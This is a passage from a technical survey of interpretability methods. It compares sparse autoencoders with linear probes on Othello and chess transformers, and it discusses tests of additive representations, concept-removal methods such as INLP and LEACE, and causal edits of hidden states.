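Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on a chess model with the same architecture. They graded the autoencoders in two ways, both based on the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found).

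Coverage finds the single latent that classifies each board feature with the highest F1 score, then averages these scores over all features. Board reconstruction can use several latents for each feature. It labels each latent with every feature that the latent predicts with at least 95% precision on 1,000 games. On 1,000 other games, it then predicts a feature whenever any latent with that label is active.

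| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained model | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

These are the best scores for each method. To see how one dictionary can score 0.52 on one measure and 0.95 on the other, suppose that four latents fire only when D3 is mine, each on a different quarter of those positions. Each latent has perfect precision but only 25% recall, which gives an F1 score of 0.4. Together they identify every case, which gives an F1 score of 1. The autoencoders therefore represent most of the board, but usually not with a single latent for each combination of square and content.

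Like coverage, the early test looked at one latent at a time, but it used a pass mark instead of an average. By that standard, Karvonen and colleagues' list of properties was no easier, because it leaves out empty squares, the only kind of property the first autoencoder found. However, they had larger dictionaries, a better Othello model and hundreds of autoencoders from which to report the best.

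The encoding of the labels does not explain the difference. The early test used relative labels, and Karvonen and colleagues took hidden states only from just before white's moves, where "white" and "mine" mean the same thing. Scoring black and white labels over all moves would have lowered the score of every latent that tracks ownership, as it did for the first linear probes.

The coverage scores for Othello may also be too low. Cao and colleagues point out that the scoring software divides by 192 features although it scores only 128 of them, so an autoencoder can't exceed 0.667. If this applies to the published table, the trained model's 0.52 becomes 0.78 and the untrained model's 0.27 becomes 0.41. A latent that is always active would score about the same as the untrained model. On average, a square is mine in roughly 26% of positions, which gives such a latent a precision of 0.26, a recall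 of 1 and an F1 score of 0.41. This match suggests that the correction is right, and that a coverage of 0.4 on Othello is no better than always-active latents would achieve.

The type of autoencoder matters too. Cao and colleagues compared eight types, each with 8,192 latents and chosen so that between 184 and 260 latents were active on an average input. Their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94.

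### Do autoencoders beat probes?

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue that autoencoders separate compositional features, those made up of simpler ones, better than linear probes do. For each layer of an Othello model, they trained autoencoders from ten random starting points, picked the 50 latents that best classified the contents of squares, and mapped which squares these latents detected. Corners and edges stood out in the first layer and central squares in later ones. For the probes, they instead mapped how many MLP neurons had weights similar to each square's "mine" direction, and this map was more diffuse.

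The two maps measure different things, so comparing them does not show which method separates features better. A diffuse map of neurons may only mean that many neurons contribute to each square.

Du and colleagues also looked for latents that detect stable discs, which no later move can flip. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.95, for a corner square. But a disc on a corner is always stable, so a latent that detects whether the corner is occupied would score just as well. The same latents scored highly on squares along the adjoining edges, where discs become stable by connecting to a corner. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their "stability" latents may detect corners and edges instead, and that the results varied between two training runs. They report no probe for stability, which would have been the natural comparison.

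Ordinary probes did better than sparse autoencoder latents in a direct comparison on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on up to 128 latents, choosing those whose average strengths differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five ordinary classifiers that used h directly, including logistic regression.

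They then asked whether a researcher who picks whichever method does best on validation data would get better test results with autoencoders among the choices. With plenty of balanced data, this researcher picked an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than without that option. Autoencoders also brought no meaningful gain when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did no better when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

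A latent can detect something narrower than its name suggests. One that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

A weak baseline can make autoencoder probes look better than they are. When Kantamneni and colleagues let autoencoder probes use every token in the text, the probes beat ordinary probes that saw only the last token on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. Giving the ordinary probes every token too cut this to 8.7%.

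The autoencoders did help the researchers notice problems in their data. One latent for ungrammatical text pointed to sentences that a well-known dataset had wrongly labelled as grammatical. Logistic regression also flagged such sentences, but the latent classified the mislabelled ones better.

These results are strong evidence against using current autoencoders just to improve classification, but weaker evidence about whether the latents are real terms. An autoencoder computes its strengths from h, so they can't add information, and Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a model's true features might help a classifier only slightly.

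Work from 2026 has not reversed the result. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces a method whose dictionaries vary less between training runs, and finds that it performs about as well as the best autoencoders on the same 113 tasks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that transcoders consistently detect particular two-word phrases better than a model's own neurons, but the neurons' mean AUROC was already 0.988. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted large errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the tests for that property.

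### Good reconstructions with the wrong terms

An autoencoder may split one feature into several latents, such as one for "D3 mine" early in the game and another for late in the game. The number of terms then depends on the size of the dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a small language model in which larger transcoders used more latents. If the transcoders had been finding a fixed list of features, the number should have levelled off.

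Absorption is harder to notice. A latent appears to detect a general feature but does not activate when a more specific latent activates instead. In the toy example, latent 1 seems to mean "D3 is mine", but it is inactive when E3 is also mine, because latent 3 then represents both. Anyone who used latent 1 to monitor D3 would miss all those positions.

The model can also depend on the remainder. Shi and colleagues cite a study of how a language model matches verbs to their subjects, in which removing the part that the autoencoders failed to rebuild severely disrupted the model. A list of named latents would therefore have left out something the model used.

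A small remainder doesn't show that the terms are right. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial hidden states with 100 entries by adding up vectors from a known set of 3,200. Two types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any vector the autoencoders learned. When some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance and found 7% to 9% of the vectors, nearly all of them common ones. Real features are probably related to one another in ways these random vectors weren't, so the exact rates may not hold for trained models.

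The same warning applies in a milder form to the board games. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on the usual measures, the number of active latents and how well the model predicts moves from the rebuilt h. Only the board measures showed that the larger dictionaries were better.

### Checking one method with the other

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches: looking for a chosen concept in a network, and breaking the network into parts before working out what each part does. A supervised probe suits the first approach, and an autoencoder suits the second. A probe is the better choice for the 64 squares of an Othello board, where exact labels are readily available. An autoencoder is more useful for finding features that no one has specified in advance. In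 the chess model, for example, Karvonen and colleagues found a latent that detects a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board.

Once a latent suggests a new feature, a researcher can write a program that labels the feature, train a probe on those labels, and test both the latent and the probe on new games. A latent with high precision but low recall may be one of several that share the feature. The probe can then find cases that the latent misses.

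Probes can also locate information that an autoencoder has lost or scattered. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains probes on the original h, the rebuilt h, the full set of strengths, and the best one, two or five latents. If accuracy falls between the original and the rebuilt h, the remainder holds some of the feature. If accuracy falls only when the probe is limited to a few latents, the feature is spread over many.

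For a single hidden state, a probe's score splits across the autoencoder's terms:

w · h = w · b + f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + w · remainder

In the toy example, the probe for D3 is w = (1, 0). Its score of 4 is the sum of 1 from b, 2.7 from latent 3 and 0.3 from the remainder. Latent 1 contributes nothing, so the split reveals the absorption. To compare directions instead of scores, one should compare decoder vectors with the feature's writing direction, not with w.

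Labels can also help choose between autoencoders. *Playing Dumb* (2026), which uses latents to steer a chess model, tracked how well single latents detected 93 labelled chess concepts, because an autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error without capturing chess structure. It kept these concepts separate from those in its main experiments, since the choice of autoencoder could otherwise have inflated the results.

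## Testing whether the terms really add

Even if probes recover every proposed term perfectly, h may not be the sum of those terms. To see why, let A and B be two independent features, each +1 or −1 equally often, and let

h = (A, B, 2AB)

The probe (1, 0, 0) recovers A without error, and (0, 1, 0) recovers B. But averaging over inputs gives the terms (A, 0, 0) and (0, B, 0), which leaves the third entry in the remainder. The three entries have variances of 1, 1 and 4, so the interaction accounts for two thirds of the total variance. If the third entry were 10AB, the interaction would account for 98%, and both probes would still be perfect.

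Changing A from −1 to +1 moves h by (2, 0, 4) when B is +1 and by (2, 0, −4) when B is −1. These shifts point 127° apart, so no single vector describes what A contributes.

Four tests can expose an interaction like this:

| Test | Result if the terms add | Result for h = (A, B, 2AB) |
|---|---|---|
| Change A in several contexts | h always moves by the same vector | h moves by (2, 0, 4) or (2, 0, −4) |
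| Fit a sum on some combinations and predict the rest | The prediction is right | For A = B = −1, the other three combinations predict (−1, −1, −6), but h is (−1, −1, 2) |
| Train a probe for A where B is +1 and use it where B is −1 | The direction still works | The direction (1, 0, 2) scores 5A in the first context and −3A in the second, so every answer is wrong |
| Remove A | B stays readable and A is gone | B stays readable, but so does A once B is known |

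The first two tests are stricter. A probe trained on both contexts could learn (1, 0, 0), which works everywhere because it ignores the interaction. A true sum can also appear to fail the third test. If the vectors for A and B aren't perpendicular, changing B shifts all the probe's scores by the same amount, so the probe needs a new constant even though its direction is still correct.

### The same change in different contexts

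If changing one token of a sequence always moves h by the same vector, three hidden states predict a fourth:

h(2 5 7) ≈ h(2 1 7) − h(3 1 0) + h(3 5 0)

Zhang and McCoy tried such analogies on their recurrent networks, using six-token sequences and changing one to three tokens. They ranked the hidden states of all the sequences in the test by cosine similarity to the prediction, and the correct one came first 99.2% of the time. They kept the starting items among the candidates, whereas a well-known early test on word vectors had excluded them, which made that test easier.

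Ranking is still a lenient test. With h = (A, B, kAB), the prediction is closest to the correct hidden state whenever k² is below 1/3, so the score can be perfect even when the interaction makes up nearly a seventh of the variance. The additive encoders that Zhang and McCoy fitted to these networks left between 1.5% and 17% of the variance unexplained.

In the embedding model ModernBERT, replacing one subject with another shifted the vector in similar directions whatever the rest of the sentence said, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between shifts. If the context-specific parts of these shifts are unrelated to one another, they make up about 11% of the shifts' squared length.

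The second test uses many combinations at once. Zhang and McCoy already ran a version of it on their encoders for sentences, whose test sentences put familiar words in familiar roles but combined them in new ways. One could estimate how much of the weaker fit for language models comes from interaction by adding terms for pairs of words, such as "chef" as subject with "see" as verb, and checking whether predictions for new sentences improve.

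Edits to several squares at once give indirect evidence that the terms add in Othello-GPT. Lee and colleagues added one vector to h for each square they wanted to change, and the model's predicted moves matched the edited board with almost no errors. But for every test position, they searched over all combinations of ten strengths per square. The result therefore shows that some weighted sum of the vectors works for each position, which is weaker evidence than showing that fixed terms add. The test also can't detect interactions that leave the predicted moves unchanged.

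A direct test would compare hidden states for boards that differ in one square but have the same move number and latest move. Such pairs are hard to find because every move changes at least two squares. It is easier to fit one model with a term per square and another that also has terms for pairs of squares, then compare their errors on new games.

### Probes that move between games

For the third test, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (*MetaOthello*, 2026) used the rules of the game as the context. They trained transformers of the same size as Othello-GPT on mixtures of ordinary Othello and one of three variants. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a flanked line. In DelFlank, flanked discs disappear from the board, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. Iago keeps the normal rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

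For each mixture, they trained separate probes for the two games on the same model and compared the probes' weights. They also looked for the rotation that best aligned one set of weights with the other.

| Compared with ordinary Othello | Cosine similarity | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | at most about 0.05 higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
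| Iago | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random baseline | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Even random weights reach 0.68 after rotation, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has many free parameters. The DelFlank result is therefore less impressive than it looks, while the Iago result is well above chance.

For NoMidFlip, the model uses nearly the same directions in both games. The remaining differences are largest for squares where the two sets of rules often disagree. The rate of disagreement explained 35% of the variance in these differences at layer 5 and 95% at layer 8, the last layer.

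In Iago, "D3 is mine" has the same relation to the other features as in ordinary Othello but points in an unrelated direction. The terms may add within each game, but across games, the game and the board interact strongly. Chawla and colleagues could undo this interaction with a single rotation fitted to hidden states from all layers. When they applied the rotation to an ordinary game at any of the first seven layers, the model predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

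They also changed the board representation with probes from the wrong game, and this worked nearly as well as the right probes, even for DelFlank. They conclude that the model shares the representation between games. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.67 to the right one still has two thirds of its length in the right direction, and they added it at all eight layers.

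A probe can also fail in a new context because the information isn't there. On move sequences that are legal in both ordinary Othello and DelFlank, the DelFlank probes were only about 67% accurate at layer 5, compared with 99% for the ordinary probes. Beyond about 12 moves, hardly any random DelFlank game is also legal in ordinary Othello, so computing the DelFlank board would rarely improve the model's predictions. Training a new probe in the new context helps distinguish missing information from a changed representation. If the new probe succeeds with a different direction, the representation has changed, but if it fails too, the information is probably missing or no longer linear.

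### A separate subspace for each factor

In a stronger form of additivity, each factor has its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, so one can read or remove a factor without changing the rest. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on data with five hidden factors, each a small random process that emitted a symbol at every step. The researchers merged the five symbols into one of 432 tokens, so nothing in the input showed that there were five factors.

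To predict the next token, the model must track what earlier tokens imply about each factor's hidden state, which takes two dimensions per factor. Five separate terms therefore need 10 dimensions. A representation of all joint possibilities needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242, of which 10 are for the separate terms and 232 for interactions.

After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in h. The predicted number was 10 for separate terms and 135 for the joint representation. The main model's width was 120, too small for the full joint representation, but Shai and colleagues report qualitatively similar results at a width of 480.

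They then varied one factor at a time. They centred the hidden states within each setting of the other four factors, pooled them across many settings, and counted the dimensions the factor used. This count goes up if the factor moves h in different directions in different contexts. In the example h = (A, B, 2AB), A and B each use two dimensions, but h has only three, so their subspaces must overlap. In the trained transformer, the counts for the five factors added up to 14, while all the data together used 12, so the subspaces were nearly but not exactly perpendicular.

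The additive structure might only reflect the data, since separate terms lose no information when the factors are independent. So Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the best guesses about different factors depend on one another. The models' representations still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near that level when 20% of tokens were replaced, but later expanded when the noise was higher. This suggests that transformers are somewhat biased toward additive representations even when interactions would improve their predictions, at least in small models trained on artificial data.

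In Othello the moves determine the whole board, so a separate term for each square would lose no information about the board. But whether a move is legal depends on several squares jointly, so interactions are most likely in the later layers, where the model computes its predictions.

### Removing a term

The fourth test depends on how one removes a feature. Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, trains a linear probe and deletes the component of h along its weight vector:

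new h = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

It then trains another probe on the result and repeats until probes do no better than guessing.

INLP treats the reading direction as if it were the writing direction. In the two-sensor example, where h = (signal + noise, noise) and the best probe is (1, −1), the first step replaces both entries with their average, signal/2 + noise, so half the signal remains. The next probe detects it along (1, 1), and deleting that direction too leaves (0, 0). This removes the signal, but also the noise, which could have been another feature.

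*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that avoids this. It rests on a proof that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any of the usual loss functions, exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to h. For a single feature with covariance vector c and least-squares weights w = Σ⁻¹c, its formula simplifies to

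new h = h − (w · (h − mean) / (w · c)) c

So LEACE measures the feature along its reading direction and subtracts it along c, the estimated writing direction. In the two-sensor example, this removes the signal and leaves (noise, noise).

The method used to remove a feature can change a study's conclusions. Amnesic probing removes a feature from a model's hidden states and treats any drop in performance as evidence that the model used the feature. *LEACE* repeats an amnesic probing experiment on parts of speech in BERT. INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than the majority baseline after INLP. With INLP, the damage to BERT's predictions was greatest at layer 6, while with LEACE it was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. INLP's result probably reflects the other information it deleted.

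A probe can also put weight on a correlated feature, even when the feature it is meant to detect would give 100% accuracy on its own. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Using the correlated feature widens the margin if it helps to separate those examples.

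Kumar and colleagues then trained classifiers that did not use a chosen feature, and removed that feature with INLP. One classifier detected number words in a sentence, and the removed feature was the sentence's length. Removing it should have made no difference, but accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%), and fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on length. Stopping early did not help, because the first few projections mixed the two features and made the classifier sensitive to length.

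A better removal method does not fully solve this problem. In the earlier example of two Othello squares whose ownership has a correlation of 0.4, h was r₁u₁ + r₂u₂. Removing r₁ with LEACE leaves

h = (r₂ − 0.4r₁)u₂

Across all positions, no linear probe can now predict r₁ better than a constant would. But among positions where the second square is mine, the coefficient of u₂ is 0.6 if the first square is also mine and 1.4 if it is yours, so a probe can read r₁ perfectly on those positions. Subtracting r₁u₁ instead leaves r₂u₂, from which a probe could still guess r₁ correctly 70% of the time, but only because the two squares are correlated.

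He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. When two yes-or-no features are associated, making the first linearly unreadable both overall and within each value of the second makes the second linearly unreadable too. After applying LEACE, they could still detect the removed attribute within groups in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces. Their variant of LEACE equalises the averages within each group, which in the Othello example deletes u₁ and leaves r₂u₂.

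A removal test should therefore look for the removed feature separately within each value of the other features. If the probe is tested on all the data together, its accuracy should be compared with what the other labels alone allow, such as the 70% above, because a probe can score well above chance even when the representation is a true sum. The example h = (A, B, 2AB) would still fail the test within each value of B, since deleting the first entry leaves 2AB, which reveals A once B is fixed.

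### Terms with more than one dimension

Some terms need more than one dimension, such as the circle of weekdays. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues on such cyclic concepts. With the days numbered d = 0 to 6, the term could be

cos(2πd/7) u + sin(2πd/7) v

where u and v are perpendicular vectors of equal length. This is one term with two dimensions. A linear probe with one weight vector per day can still identify every day, because each point on the circle lies furthest out in its own direction.

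To test additivity here, one should compare the change from Monday to Tuesday across different sentences. The changes from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday will differ even if the terms add perfectly, because they point in different directions around the circle of days.

Calculating with circles can produce real interactions. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) studies a small transformer trained to add two numbers, a and b, and keep only the remainder after division by a prime. Its MLP block computes values such as

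cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where w is a fixed frequency. These products depend on a and b jointly, so no sum of a term for a and a term for b can reproduce them. If one instead chooses a + b as the factor, the same values are part of an ordinary circular term.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers. They found that in its final hidden states, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism. One direction separates even digits from odd ones, and two more place each digit on a pentagon according to its remainder when divided by 5. Digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, are at matching corners of the two pentagons.

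The prism is a single three-dimensional term if the digit is the factor, and a sum of two smaller terms if the factors are parity and remainder. Bai and colleagues also needed a slower wave, cos(2πn/10) and its sine, to reconstruct the hidden states of digit n. This wave changes sign whenever n rises by 5, which makes it an interaction between parity and remainder. If the digit is treated as one factor, this wave is part of the digit's term.

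The same model also contains a simple case of addition. Many of its first-layer attention heads attend to just two digits, one from each number. If a head gives them fixed weights α and 1 − α, its output is

α × (vector for the first digit) + (1 − α) × (vector for the second digit)

Plots of these outputs show one cluster for each value of one digit, and the values of the other digit form the same shape inside every cluster. This is the pattern expected of a sum under the first test.

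Terms can also add without having separate directions. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues reported that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence distinguish positions by magnitude. As a simplified version, suppose the network stores three tokens as

h = v₁ + 0.1v₂ + 0.01v₃

where each v is the vector for a token and the same token always has the same vector. Replacing the second token always moves h by the same amount, so the terms add exactly. But a linear probe for the second token struggles, because changes in the first token move h ten times as far along the same directions. Projecting out those directions would delete all three tokens at once.

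This coding breaks the assumption that each term has its own subspace, but it doesn't break additivity. It may explain why linear probes often missed the first token in Zhang and McCoy's reversing GRU. Periodic structure doesn't guarantee a good probe score either. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periodic structure in the number representations of all the language models it compares, but a linear classifier can separate the numbers in only some of those models. When probes fail, the first two tests can still be used, because they compare hidden states directly, without a linear readout.

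## Changing one term and checking the model's output

Researchers can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether later layers use the term it reads. To test that, they edit h in the middle of a run and check the model's output. For Othello, they compare the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

### Scoring an edit

Li and colleagues set up the test that later studies of Othello-GPT adapted:

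1. Give the model the start of a game and pick one square.
2. Choose a new content for that square and work out which moves are legal on the new board.
3. Edit the last token's hidden state until the probe reports the new board.
4. Count the moves that the model wrongly allows and those it wrongly excludes.
5. Count the same errors for the model without an edit.

For example, after black opens at D3, white can play C3, C5 or E3. If we flip the disc on D4 to white, the legal moves become C5, D2, D6, E3 and F4. A model that still predicts the original moves makes four errors, because it includes C3 and leaves out D2, D6 and F4. A perfect edit reduces the number of errors to zero.

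No legal game reaches this altered board, because black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white one. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. The second group is a stricter test, since those boards can't have appeared in the model's training data.

They counted the N most probable moves as the model's predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the new board. Each illegal move among the predictions displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 errors means that at most 6% of the edits produced any error. This measure ignores how probable the moves are. Baldwin notes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* that in Nanda's first edits, the newly legal moves had much lower probabilities than the original ones. Lee and colleagues instead count every move with a probability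 above 1%.

### Editing methods compared

Li and colleagues edit h with the gradient of a nonlinear probe. They keep the probe fixed, measure its loss against the desired board, and repeatedly move h in the direction that lowers this loss:

new h = h − α × (gradient of the loss with respect to h)

Here α sets the step size. They got the best results by starting after layer 4 and repeating the edit after every later layer.

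Nanda and colleagues replace this search with one addition per layer, h + αw, where w is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty".

| Edit | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient steps, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a probe direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding a probe direction, after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
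| Subtracting the "just flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Simple addition works as well as the gradient search, which is strong evidence that the linear directions affect the model's predictions. The fourth row shows that the model still responds to edits of the board late in the game, when the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Any shortcut the model has therefore doesn't fully replace the board representation. The last row suggests that the record of recent flips also affects the next move, though this edit works less well.

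A single edit often fails because later layers can undo it. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 in the model's representation after layer 5, and the next layer flipped it back. The edit lasted only when they repeated it at later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers for the change to last. They suggest that information from earlier layers may remain in the residual stream, or that later layers may compensate for the edit.

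In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) edited one layer at a time in models with one to eight layers. They took two possible next moves, ran the model on the second, and changed h so that a linear probe's output would match the board after the first move. They then measured the cosine similarity between the edited output and the model's output for the first move, averaged over 50 games.

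In the eight-layer model, these edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no visible effect at the last two layers, although linear probes there were 99.5% accurate, probably because the model had already converted the board into move predictions by then. This result also makes it less likely that, when every layer is edited, the last edit directly raises the scores of particular moves instead of changing the board the model works from.

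A probe could read the board from a one-layer model about as well as from the first layer of the larger model, where it was 91% accurate. But editing the one-layer model's board representation didn't change its predicted moves as expected. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the small model doesn't use this representation. However, only the output layer comes after the edited hidden state, so the model could have used board information earlier, inside its single layer. A four-layer model with one attention head per layer responded to edits much as the eight-layer model did.

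### Strengths chosen case by case

When Lee and colleagues edited several squares at once, errors were close to zero on 1,000 held-out positions, whether they used ordinary probe directions or vectors from their tensor product probe. They edited every layer and used only target boards that had no isolated groups of discs and whose set of legal moves differed from the original board's.

But their search over ten strengths per square, from 0.25 to 2.5, can inflate the success rate. Two squares give 100 combinations to try for each position, and three give 1,000. If each setting had an independent 20% chance of producing the right moves, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. Real settings aren't independent, so the inflation is smaller. But picking the best setting still requires knowing the right moves.

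Testing whether one fixed edit works would require choosing the strengths on positions separate from the test positions, then keeping them fixed. A ridge penalty chosen by intervention should also be chosen on separate positions. Running the same search with random directions would show how much of the success comes from the search.

### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

Researchers rarely know exactly what a language model should output after they edit its hidden state, so they often measure how many answers change. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly, then had it label factual statements true or false. They split its layer 20 hidden state into the terms of a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents.

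One ranking ordered the latents by the size of w · d, the alignment between the probe's direction and the latent's decoder vector. The other ordered them by how much a small change in the latent's strength would affect the gap between the scores for "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 latents, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. Their rank correlation was also low, at 0.10.

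They then removed 16 latents at a time by subtracting their terms from h:

| Latents removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Selected to reproduce the probe's score | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing larger sets of shared latents changed up to 27% of answers in the main experiment. Removing them did not make the model more honest. In one test, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model kept giving valid answers, so the changed answers don't come from a general breakdown.

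The first row complicates the title's claim. Tiwari and colleagues chose its latents using the probe and the latents' strengths, but not the model's sensitivity, yet this set changed more answers than the shared one. A well-aligned latent that is rarely active contributes little to the probe's score, and removing it has little effect. The evidence therefore counts against ranking terms by alignment alone, but not against using probes to find important terms. Deleting the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction itself affects the model's output. These results come from one model and one layer. On held-out statements, the shared latents' lead over an equal number of probe-only latents was smaller (12.2% against 8.5%).

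### Values that never occur naturally

An edit can combine values that are normal separately but never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with hidden states that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1 and is centred on (0, 0), the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

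A later neuron might compute max(0, x + y − 1.5). It outputs 0 for every natural state, because x + y never exceeds 1.41 inside the disc. At (1, 1) it outputs 0.5, so the edit activates a part of the network that is inactive in normal runs. Grant and colleagues call such cases pernicious. They call a departure from natural states harmless if it doesn't affect later computations, though whether it counts as harmless depends on what the researcher is claiming. All three common methods they tested produced unnatural hidden states: shifts along a difference of means, replacement by an autoencoder's reconstruction, and interchange interventions found with a version of DAS.

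One safeguard is to measure how far the edited h lies from natural hidden states. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance from the mean in units of the natural spread in each direction:

D = √((h − mean) · Σ⁻¹(h − mean))

By default, it flags edits with D above 2. This threshold is far too low for a whole hidden state. Each of 512 uncorrelated directions adds about 1 to D², so an ordinary hidden state of width 512 has a D of about √512, or 23. Comparing D with its values for held-out natural states is better, and for Othello-GPT these states should come from the same move number. Grant and colleagues also propose learning the directions for an intervention with a penalty that keeps edited states closer to natural ones.

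Testing a precise prediction also helps rule out accidental side effects. When Li and colleagues edited the model's representation to encode unreachable boards, the model produced the specific moves that the rules require for those boards. An accidental side effect would be unlikely to do that a thousand times.

### Dormant pathways

Even an edit that produces exactly the right output can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that simply copies its input x:

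h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third entry carries x to the output. The first also contains x, but it doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we swap the component along (1, 1, 0) from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The source state is (5, 0, 5) and the base state is (1, 0, 1). The swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if (1, 1, 0) carried the signal, but the network never uses that direction to carry it. The swap changes the dormant second entry only because the first entry differs between the runs.

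To detect this, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that the later weights map to zero and repeat the swap. In the toy network, this leaves the direction (0, 1, 0). Both runs are zero along it, so the swap has no effect.

The same effect appeared in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave something to", where the right answer is "Mary". DAS found a direction in the eighth MLP layer that seemed to store the order of the names. Swapping along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% without the ignored part of the direction. Swapping the layer's entire activation didn't reduce the preference at all. By contrast, swapping along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7% with the ignored part and 127.5% without it. A reduction above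 100% means the model came to favour the wrong name on average.

MLP layers are especially prone to this because their internal vectors have more dimensions than their outputs. In GPT-2 Small, 3,072 activations produce 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that edits to the residual stream, such as those on Othello-GPT, are less vulnerable. But these edits are harder to check, because many later components read from the stream and no single matrix can be used to find the directions that affect none of them. One can still check whether h naturally varies along the part of the direction that affects the output.

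### Edits that also move other features

When Baldwin flipped A1 in a model of the same design as Othello-GPT, the probe showed that B2 had flipped too. The model then gave too little probability to B4, a legal move. Baldwin couldn't tell whether the model mixes the two squares or whether the probe for A1 had learned to use B2 as a clue.

Suppose the probe directions for two squares are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding the first direction to h raises the first score by 1 and the second by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) also raises the first score by 1 but leaves the second unchanged. For many squares, the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of probe directions gives the smallest change to h that produces the desired scores.

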